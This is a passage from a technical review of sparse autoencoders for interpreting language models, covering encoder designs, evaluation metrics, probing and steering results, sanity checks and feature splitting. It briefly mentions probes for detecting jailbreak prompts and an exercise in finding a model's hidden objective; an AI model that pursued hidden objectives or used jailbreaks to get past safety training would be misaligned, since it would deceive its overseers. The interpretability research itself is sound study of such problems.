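A better encoder does not help much if the dictionary is wrong, as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on artificial data. Encoder and dictionary problems can also interact. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with an iterative method and allowed it only 10 active latents per token. Dictionaries from SAEs trained with about 100 active latents did better in this test than those from SAEs trained with about 10.

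### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty causes a separate error. Suppose only one latent is active, its direction is correct, and the true value is x. If the latent has the value a, the loss is

(x − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at

a = x − λ/2

The value that minimizes the loss is therefore always too small, even though a perfect reconstruction is possible. With λ = 1, a feature with the value 1 comes out as 0.5. With λ = 0.2, values of 1 and 0.3 become 0.9 and 0.2, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. This shrinkage lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error, but it does not make the latents sparser unless a value reaches zero.

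Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute because it does have a useful gradient, though it penalizes a latent for its size as well as for being active.

The L1 penalty evidently leads to worse directions as well as shrunken values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried correcting the values after training by freezing an SAE's directions and learning a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement that their own design achieved. Gao and colleagues also found that correcting the values of the active latents closed only part of the gap between standard SAEs and theirs.

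A plain ReLU can also make an active feature's value too small. In the pentagon of the toy models, using a negative bias to remove the interference of 0.31 between neighbors reduced a feature with the value 0.5 to 0.28. A threshold that sets everything below 0.4 to zero and leaves the rest unchanged works better. Features with the values 1 and 0.5 are then both exact and their neighbors are zero, but the SAE misses a feature whenever its value is below 0.4. The following four designs all decide whether a latent is active separately from estimating its value.

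### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues makes the decision and the estimate with two different sums. Latent j is active if

gⱼ = eⱼ·(h − c) + bⱼ

is positive, and its value is then

zⱼ = ReLU(rⱼ·eⱼ·(h − c) + b′ⱼ)

Both use the same weights eⱼ, but the second has its own scale rⱼ and bias b′ⱼ. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of gⱼ. Since the penalty does not depend on rⱼ or b′ⱼ, training can adjust them until the values are no longer too small.

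Each gate switches abruptly from off to on, so the switch provides no gradient. If the gates received a gradient only from the penalty, they would all close. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore add a third term to the loss, which measures how well the positive parts of the gⱼ could reconstruct the activation vector through a frozen copy of the decoder. This term keeps the gates open for useful latents.

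Running the decoder twice increases the computation per training step by 50 percent, so the researchers gave the standard SAEs 50 percent more latents to make the comparison fair. At many sites, the Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents to reach the same fidelity. Human raters could not clearly tell which design had more interpretable latents.

### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE, based on a design Makhzani and Frey published in 2013, keeps the K largest weighted sums for each activation vector and sets the others to zero. The loss is just the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the values that are kept. K also directly sets the number of active latents, whereas finding a suitable λ takes several training runs.

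The main drawback of a TopK SAE is that it gives every token the same number of latents, K, however much or little there is to represent. K is in effect a guess at k, the number of active features, which varies. A wrong guess can make the SAE miss most of the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on artificial data with 128 features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the directions with K = 20 but only 23.4 percent with K = 50. TopK SAEs also adapt to the K they were trained with, so the reconstruction gets worse if we let many more latents through afterward.

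BatchTopK, the design of Bussmann and colleagues, fixes only the average. For a batch of B activation vectors, it keeps the B·K largest weighted sums in the whole batch. Suppose K is 2 and the batch consists of two vectors with these sums:

- first vector: 5, 4, 3, 0.5
- second vector: 2, 0.2, 0.1, 0

TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first vector and 2 and 0.2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first vector gets three latents and the second gets one. In a trained SAE, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The tokens that activated very few latents included the marker at the start of each text, which contains little information.

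During training, whether a latent fires therefore depends on which other texts are in the batch. This would be unacceptable in use, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with a fixed threshold: the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. The SAE then works slightly differently in use than in training, and the researcher still has to choose the average number of active latents.

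### JumpReLU

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each latent a learned threshold θⱼ. The latent equals its weighted sum if that sum is above θⱼ, and zero otherwise. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents. It does not depend on how large their values are, so it causes no shrinkage.

The thresholds are hard to train. For a single input, a tiny change in θⱼ almost never changes the loss, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off for the few inputs where its sum was just above the old threshold. For each of these inputs, switching the latent off removes a penalty of λ but usually increases the reconstruction error. Training raises the threshold if the average increase in error is smaller than λ and lowers it if the increase is larger.

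The method estimates this balance using only inputs whose sums fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow to contain enough inputs, and biased if the window is too wide.

JumpReLU SAEs need no sorting and no second pass through the decoder, so a training step takes less compute than with TopK or Gated SAEs. But λ controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so reaching a particular number can take several training runs. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have more latents that fire on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs do. In the JumpReLU SAEs, these latents tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06 percent of the total.

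After training, three of the four designs are closely related. A JumpReLU SAE has a threshold for each latent, and a BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that a Gated SAE with shared weights can be rewritten as a JumpReLU SAE. The three designs differ in how training sets the thresholds and directions.

None of the four designs closes the amortization gap. Each active latent still takes its value from one weighted sum, so the argument about the three directions applies to all of them. Shrinkage does not cause the values of 0.5 in that example, which would remain even if λ were zero.

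### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. It measures sparsity, but it counts a latent with value 0.01 the same as one with value 10. Standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. L0 also does not show whether the SAE uses as many latents as the network has active features, because nobody knows how many features are active.

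Unexplained variance measures the error of the reconstruction:

(average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − average h|²)

The normalized reconstruction error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation vector. It gives the most weight to directions along which the activations vary most, regardless of how much those directions affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the area around one such direction, although replacing the values along that direction at tokens after the first hardly changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve both later activations and the model's output used only two latents for the same area.

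Even together, a low L0 and low unexplained variance do not prove that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own latent. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with an L0 of 1, without separating any features.

For the third score, researchers replace the activation vectors with their reconstructions while the language model is running, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The increase in prediction loss shows whether the SAE preserves what the model uses. Many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered:

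1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" means that every activation at the site is set to zero. This percentage depends heavily on how much damage the zeros do, as two of the standard SAEs for Gemma-7B show:

| Site | Normal loss | With reconstruction | With zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 2.543 | 2.892 | 19.589 | 98% |
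| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.543 | 2.565 | 2.588 | 51% |

The first SAE has a much higher score but increases the loss 16 times as much. The model can hardly work without its residual stream, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the computation needed to train a language model with the same loss. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computation.

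### Designs in use in 2026

No design has replaced the others. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still lists the ReLU with an L1 penalty and TopK as popular choices. BatchTopK is common in new work. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, with a fixed threshold after training. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, also use BatchTopK. JumpReLU is the basis of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, so researchers can study these models without training their own SAEs.

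The published comparisons do not settle which design is best. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU and a smaller increase in loss. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again gave better reconstructions, but its increase in loss was smaller only with 16 active latents per token, the lowest number tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, conclude that reconstruction alone is not enough to rank the designs and recommend comparing SAEs only at the same average sparsity and on the same data.

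## Testing whether the recovered directions are features of the network

Since a good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE's latents match features, researchers look for further evidence about individual latents, which can support four claims of increasing strength:

1. Someone can describe in words when the latent is active.
2. The latent predicts a property that the researchers chose in advance.
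3. Changing the latent's value changes the network's behavior in a way that fits the description.
4. The network itself relies on the latent's direction when it processes ordinary inputs.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. For example, a latent might be active whenever a text mentions a dog, even though no later layer uses its direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats describing a component and validating the description as separate steps. Shi and colleagues use a similar six-level scale, which ranks a successful probe low and an explanation of the network's computation highest.

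### Descriptions, from small models to GPT-4

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small open models from the Pythia series and automatically scored how interpretable the latents were. One language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another predicted the latent's activity from the description alone. The latents scored better than neurons, random directions and the directions found by PCA. The researchers also edited latents while a Pythia model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They changed the answer with smaller edits than they needed along PCA directions, which is early evidence for the third claim.

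In the same year, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They found latents for DNA sequences, legal text and Arabic script. A rater who did not know which were latents and which were neurons found the latents much easier to interpret. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the Arabic latent. When the researchers held a latent at a high value, the model produced text of the matching kind. In larger SAEs, some latents split into several narrower ones.

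The third claim was unusually easy to test in the one-layer model. No further layers follow its neurons, so Bricken and colleagues could calculate from the weights which output tokens each latent promotes. In a deeper model, later layers can transform what a latent adds or leave it unused.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. One latent was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. When they held this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the latent's direction can affect behavior, but such values never occur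 in normal use.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They tested whether latents matched properties listed in advance, whether explanations predicted a latent's activity with few false alarms and few misses, and whether removing a latent affected only a small part of the output. Larger SAEs generally did better on all three tests. This trend supports building larger SAEs, but the tests do not measure how many of GPT-4's features the largest one found.

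False alarms matter because a description can score well and still be far too broad. In a common version of the automated test, half of the texts activate the latent and half do not. Suppose predictions based on a description are correct for 90 percent of the texts in each half. If the latent is active on only one text in 1,000 in normal use, the description will match about 100 inactive texts for every active one, so almost all of its matches will be false alarms.

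### Detecting a property

If latents match the concepts a network uses, they should make good detectors, especially when training data are scarce or unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with other methods, including ordinary linear probes, that used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

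Reporting only the best of many SAEs would have favored SAEs by chance, so Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose a method for each task, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain when there were few examples or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary linear probes did better on average than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong.

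SAE probes also did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because the texts were in another language. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the SAE probe used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe slightly, so irrelevant latents were part of the problem.

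These experiments mostly used activations at the last token, while other researchers had reported good results from combining latents across a whole text. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, positive results on Gemma came from comparisons with last-token probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes all the tokens too, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank. The choice of comparison therefore affects the results, but it may not explain every disagreement, since the studies also used different data and classifiers.

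On natural text, faulty labels could explain why SAEs score below probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations with known features. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that the method finds, and its maximum is 1. Faulty labels therefore do not explain this gap, but the probes needed labels for all 4,096 features tested. SAEs are meant for networks whose features are still unknown, so no such labels exist.

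*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published descriptions of SAE latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The table gives averages over two layers in each model. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

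| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

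The last two rows suggest that many of the descriptions were wrong or too vague. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the latent that best separated the labeled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts were easy to detect without looking inside the model.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text.

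Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. No single latent separated the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE was the worse tool for this task, and there are several possible explanations. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many features, in which case the SAE could be working correctly without a latent for it. Or the model may have a feature for harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn.

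### Steering

To test steering, *AxBench* changed the model's activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

Prompting did best for steering, with an average score of 0.894, while SAE latents scored 0.165. Linear probes scored only 0.098, although they were among the best detectors. A direction that can be used to detect a concept therefore does not necessarily make the model write about it. Choosing latents with labeled examples made detection much better but did not improve steering.

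The strong result for prompting is weak evidence about whether latents match features, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and a prompt can use everything the model knows about a concept. The comparison with the difference between average activations is more informative, since that method also adds a single direction. It scored 0.239, higher than the SAE latents. However, it had labeled examples of the concept, while the SAE latents relied on automatic descriptions. Wu and colleagues partly blamed those descriptions for the latents' poor result.

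In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced those descriptions with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept only common tags and latents that seemed able to influence the output, then selected up to 50 matches per forum.

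With these labels, steering with SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA scores from *AxBench* and matched them on several forums. In one example, the researchers activated an "alcohol" latent and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2.

The gain is real, but the two experiments test different things. *AxBench* starts with 500 concepts and needs a direction for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search for matches between latents and topics and then test the best ones. The LoRA scores also come from the original set of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment therefore shows that some latents steer well when they have good labels, but not that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user needs. Prompting still did better, and they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B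 well with the same approach.

Their results also support the third claim for the latents they selected. They matched latents to tags using only the posts that activated the latents, yet activating the latents usually made the model write about those tags. Leaving out the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference.

Two other positive results concern different tasks. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, selected latents whose activity correlated with correct answers and kept those that helped when amplified. The method improved results by 27.1 percent on 108 examples from HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, and by 3.3 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It was about as accurate as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found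 that partly suppressing SAE latents controlled concepts more precisely than partly suppressing the model's own units. This finding does not rebut the *AxBench* result on prompting.

### Google DeepMind's lower priority for SAEs

The experiment on harmful requests was part of a wider reassessment at Google DeepMind, whose researchers had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and released Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues announced that the team was giving basic SAE research lower priority. They did not think their own result alone justified this, but Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent advantage from SAEs in probing, Wu and colleagues had found none in steering, and another group had found none in removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

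Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, finding tasks where they beat simpler methods should not be so hard. The clearest successes were on narrow tasks, such as preventing a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labeled data were scarce. The researchers speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless. They hoped for more work on why SAEs fail and less on small improvements in sparsity and reconstruction.

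They also kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and unexplained behavior. In their own study, they had used latents to find that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. They removed this difference because a probe could have learned it instead of harmful intent.

SAEs may be better suited to exploration than to classification, because the user does not have to know in advance what to look for. But simpler methods sometimes work for exploration too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in datasets without using SAEs. Anthropic researchers used SAEs in an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and found that semantic search, which looks for texts with similar meanings, was also effective.

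### Effects on ordinary text

Steering often pushes a latent far beyond its usual range. A better test of what the network itself uses is to remove a latent on a text that activates it and leave everything else unchanged. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) did this for latents whose purpose they had predicted from the weights.

For each latent, the researchers calculated which output tokens its decoder direction promotes most, looking for latents that strongly promote a group of related tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". About a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B met their criteria. They then removed 100 of these latents per layer, one at a time, in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the change in the score of the token each latent promotes most. As a control, they removed another latent that was active at the same place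 in the text and had a contribution of the same size, but did not promote a group of related tokens.

The selected latents had a larger effect than the controls in 88 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change in the token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the selected latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. A change of 1 in this score multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7.

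This is better evidence for the fourth claim than extreme steering, because each latent started at a value that real text produced. But part of the effect follows from how the latents were selected. The residual stream carries a latent's contribution directly to the output, so a direction that points toward certain tokens will tend to raise their scores. The test does not show that intermediate layers use the latent as a unit. It also provides little evidence about the other three quarters of latents in the Gemma models, some of which may control which tokens the model attends to instead of promoting particular words.

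### Random networks and random directions

If SAEs reveal what a network has learned, they should give much worse results for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents received description scores similar to those from trained transformers, and other common measures of SAE quality were broadly similar. This held for different model sizes and layers.

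A random transformer still receives real text, so its activation vectors depend on which tokens are present. Words occur in sparse and regular patterns, so an SAE can find an easily described latent for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about that word. The experiment shows that a describable latent is not necessarily a learned feature. It does not show that the latents of trained networks are equally meaningless, because the scores do not measure how abstract a concept is. A latent for one word can get the same score as a latent that responds to mentions of a bridge in several languages.

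In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language models and restricted the SAEs instead. One control fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value and trained only the other parts. Another let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value (the dot product of the two after scaling them to length 1) at 0.8 or more. The third fixed the encoder's weights, leaving each latent's threshold as the only way for training to adjust when that latent was active.

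The SAEs had 73,728 latents and used the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. SAEs whose directions could move only slightly had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In one comparison, they explained 79 percent of the variance, while the fully trained SAEs explained 85 percent. Even SAEs with completely random directions matched the fully trained ones at detecting a concept from a single latent; both had an accuracy of 0.70.

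Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether researchers could edit one fact without changing others. They took the activations for "Paris", replaced some latent values with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still answering that its people speak French. They used training to select which latents to replace. SAEs whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points did as well as fully trained ones, and sometimes better. The third claim therefore also needs a control, because a large enough set of nearly random directions can be used to make such edits.

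Latents with "nearly random" directions can still learn a lot. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction perpendicular to some feature direction, and training changes it to 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times the feature direction. The new direction has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the old direction, which satisfies the limit, and 0.6 with the feature direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can also freely adjust the encoder, which determines when each latent is active.

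SAEs with completely fixed directions are therefore the stricter control, and they fell short of the trained SAEs on some tests. They explained 58 percent of the variance in the comparison where fully trained SAEs explained 85 percent. For editing facts, they scored between 0.57 and 0.62, while the trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74. Learned directions help, but some popular tests hardly measure the difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

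They tested recovery directly on artificial data with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common features.

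The setting is demanding because the layer has only about half the dimensions at which simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues began to recover feature values when the directions were known. That threshold is about 2k·ln(n/k), which would be about 200 dimensions here. TopK nevertheless learned the directions when all features were equally common, so the other designs' failure in that case was a failure of training, which their reconstruction scores did not reveal.

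### Dark matter

Even the best SAEs leave part of each activation vector unexplained. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used the term dark matter for the whole reconstruction error, h − ĥ, whatever its cause. Wattenberg and Viégas had earlier used the term for relations that an SAE would miss.

Much of an SAE's reconstruction error is systematic. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the original activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its length, which would not be possible if the error were only random noise. Larger SAEs also mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

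Missing latents are one possible cause of linearly predictable error. If a feature has no latent and its direction overlaps little with the others, a linear map can recover the feature's value from the activation vector and predict its contribution to the error. But error can also be linearly predictable when no features are missing. If every reconstruction is 10 percent too short, the error is 0.1 times the activation vector, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Engels and colleagues found more evidence of unlearned features in the linearly predictable part of the error than in the rest. The rest still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size, and a slower, iterative encoder reduced this part only slightly.

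Two earlier results also suggest that the remainder contains useful information. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. In the DeepMind study, Smith and colleagues found that linear probes for harmful intent did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts when trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations.

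Larger SAEs reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. For their TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalized reconstruction error as

0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the computation used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4. If the formula held that far, an SAE trained with as much computation as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15. With unlimited computation, the error would approach 0.09. Such an extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, and a better design could change the curve.

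Steering experiments usually correct for the SAE's reconstruction error. Following Templeton and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen compute the error first, change the latent, and then add the error back. The model therefore keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so successful steering does not show that the latents alone are enough to run the model.

### Reconstruction error as lost computation

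To test whether the latents are enough to preserve the network's predictions, researchers have to run the network on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. The resulting increase in prediction loss often looks small, but late in training even small improvements in loss require a great deal of computation. With Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, for example, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

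A rough version of the same conversion works for other models. In scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, a language model's loss is approximately proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is now the model's own training computation. If the loss rises by a factor r, the equivalent computation therefore changes by a factor of r^(−20). For the two Gemma-7B SAEs whose "loss recovered" scores were so misleading, this gives:

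| Site | Factor r | Loss recovered | Equivalent computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 1.137 | 98% | about 8% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 1.009 | 51% | about 84% |

The exact percentages depend on the scaling law, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs to older models. But the two measures rank the SAEs in opposite orders, and the one based on computation agrees with the actual increase in loss.

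We can't tell from the lost computation which abilities the model has lost. An SAE could preserve everything relevant to one task and still perform badly on this measure, because prediction loss covers all kinds of text. But an explanation of the whole model must still account for whatever causes the loss. Explaining a computation that runs through several layers may also require an SAE at each layer, and their errors can add up.

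*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) fine-tunes the language model itself to work with the SAE. This can make the combined system more useful, but the latents then describe a slightly different network from the one the researchers set out to explain.

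## Split, absorbed and merged features

If a network represents a red square by adding a "red" direction and a "square" direction, an SAE can reconstruct the sum with a single latent for "red square" instead of separate latents for "red" and "square". SAE training rewards sparsity, so it favors the single latent over the two that match the network's features.

### Why a sparsity penalty works against composition

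Suppose the directions for colors and shapes all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. A red square then has the activation vector red + square, whose length is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. An SAE can represent it with two latents or with one:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Total activation | Latents for 2 colors and 2 shapes | Latents for 10 colors and 10 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per color and per shape | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
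| One latent per combination | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 100 |

The "red square" latent has the value 1.41 because training keeps its decoder direction at length 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector exactly, but the combination latent lowers the L1 penalty by 29 percent. In a TopK SAE, using it also frees one of the K places for another latent.

The second dictionary's only disadvantage is its size. A small SAE has to learn colors and shapes separately because it has too few latents to use 100 on their combinations. As the dictionary grows, we should expect latents for combinations to appear, and with enough of them, separate latents for "red" and "square" become unnecessary. The SAE's loss would keep falling while its latents moved further from the features that the network adds together. The dictionary would end up resembling Thorpe's local code even though the network uses composition.

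This calculation assumes that both features have the same strength. If "red" has the value 1 and "square" has 0.5, a latent that mixes them equally has the value 1.06 and leaves a squared error of 0.125, but it lowers the total activation from 1.5 to 1.06. If we ignore shrinkage, the mixed latent has the lower loss only when λ, the weight of the penalty, is above about 0.28. Features that vary independently in strength are therefore harder to merge.

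### Colors and shapes in a toy model

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with two colors and two shapes. They trained the ReLU toy model with two dimensions on inputs that always contained one color and one shape. The model represented the two colors as opposite directions along one line and the two shapes as opposite directions along a perpendicular line. They then trained SAEs on the model's activation vectors.

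When the color and the shape always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned combinations. Among five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one had any latents for an individual color or shape. A commenter objected that the combinations were the real features of this dataset, and Anders agreed. With equal strengths, all activation vectors lie on the two diagonals of the plane and contain no evidence of the separate colors and shapes.

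In a second dataset, the strengths varied independently, so the activation vectors filled a square. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently, which the L1 penalty can explain. If the color and shape each have their own latent, a color of strength a and a shape of strength b produce a total activation of a + b. Latents on the diagonals can also reconstruct the vector exactly, with a total activation of √2 times the larger of a and b. For strengths between 0 and 1, the total averages 1 with separate color and shape latents and 0.94 with diagonal latents. Both dictionaries generally use two latents per input, so the diagonals lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

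The SAEs found the separate features more often when 75 percent of the inputs contained only a color or only a shape, but no learning rate or penalty strength made this reliable. An extra penalty on similar decoder directions didn't help. But four features in two dimensions is an extreme case. Another commenter pointed to a similar experiment by Sharkey's group with many more features and dimensions, in which some settings recovered the original features.

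### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for cases where several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent in a smaller SAE. For example, one of their SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three latents for it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who needs a detector for the letter can use both. But if the network has a feature for the letter regardless of case, no single latent matches it.

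In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents between SAEs of different sizes to measure how much of the larger SAE is new. If adding a latent from the larger SAE improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

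One comparison used two SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger SAE, 657 latents, or 43 percent, had no close match in the smaller one. One of these was active for the phrase "make sure". The other 57 percent largely represented the same information as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. Some came from splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a "red square" latent would resemble separate latents for "red" and "square".

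### Absorption

In absorption, the general latent remains but does not activate in certain cases, because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. Chanin and colleagues discovered this with a spelling task. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at that word, and then looked for latents that matched the probes.

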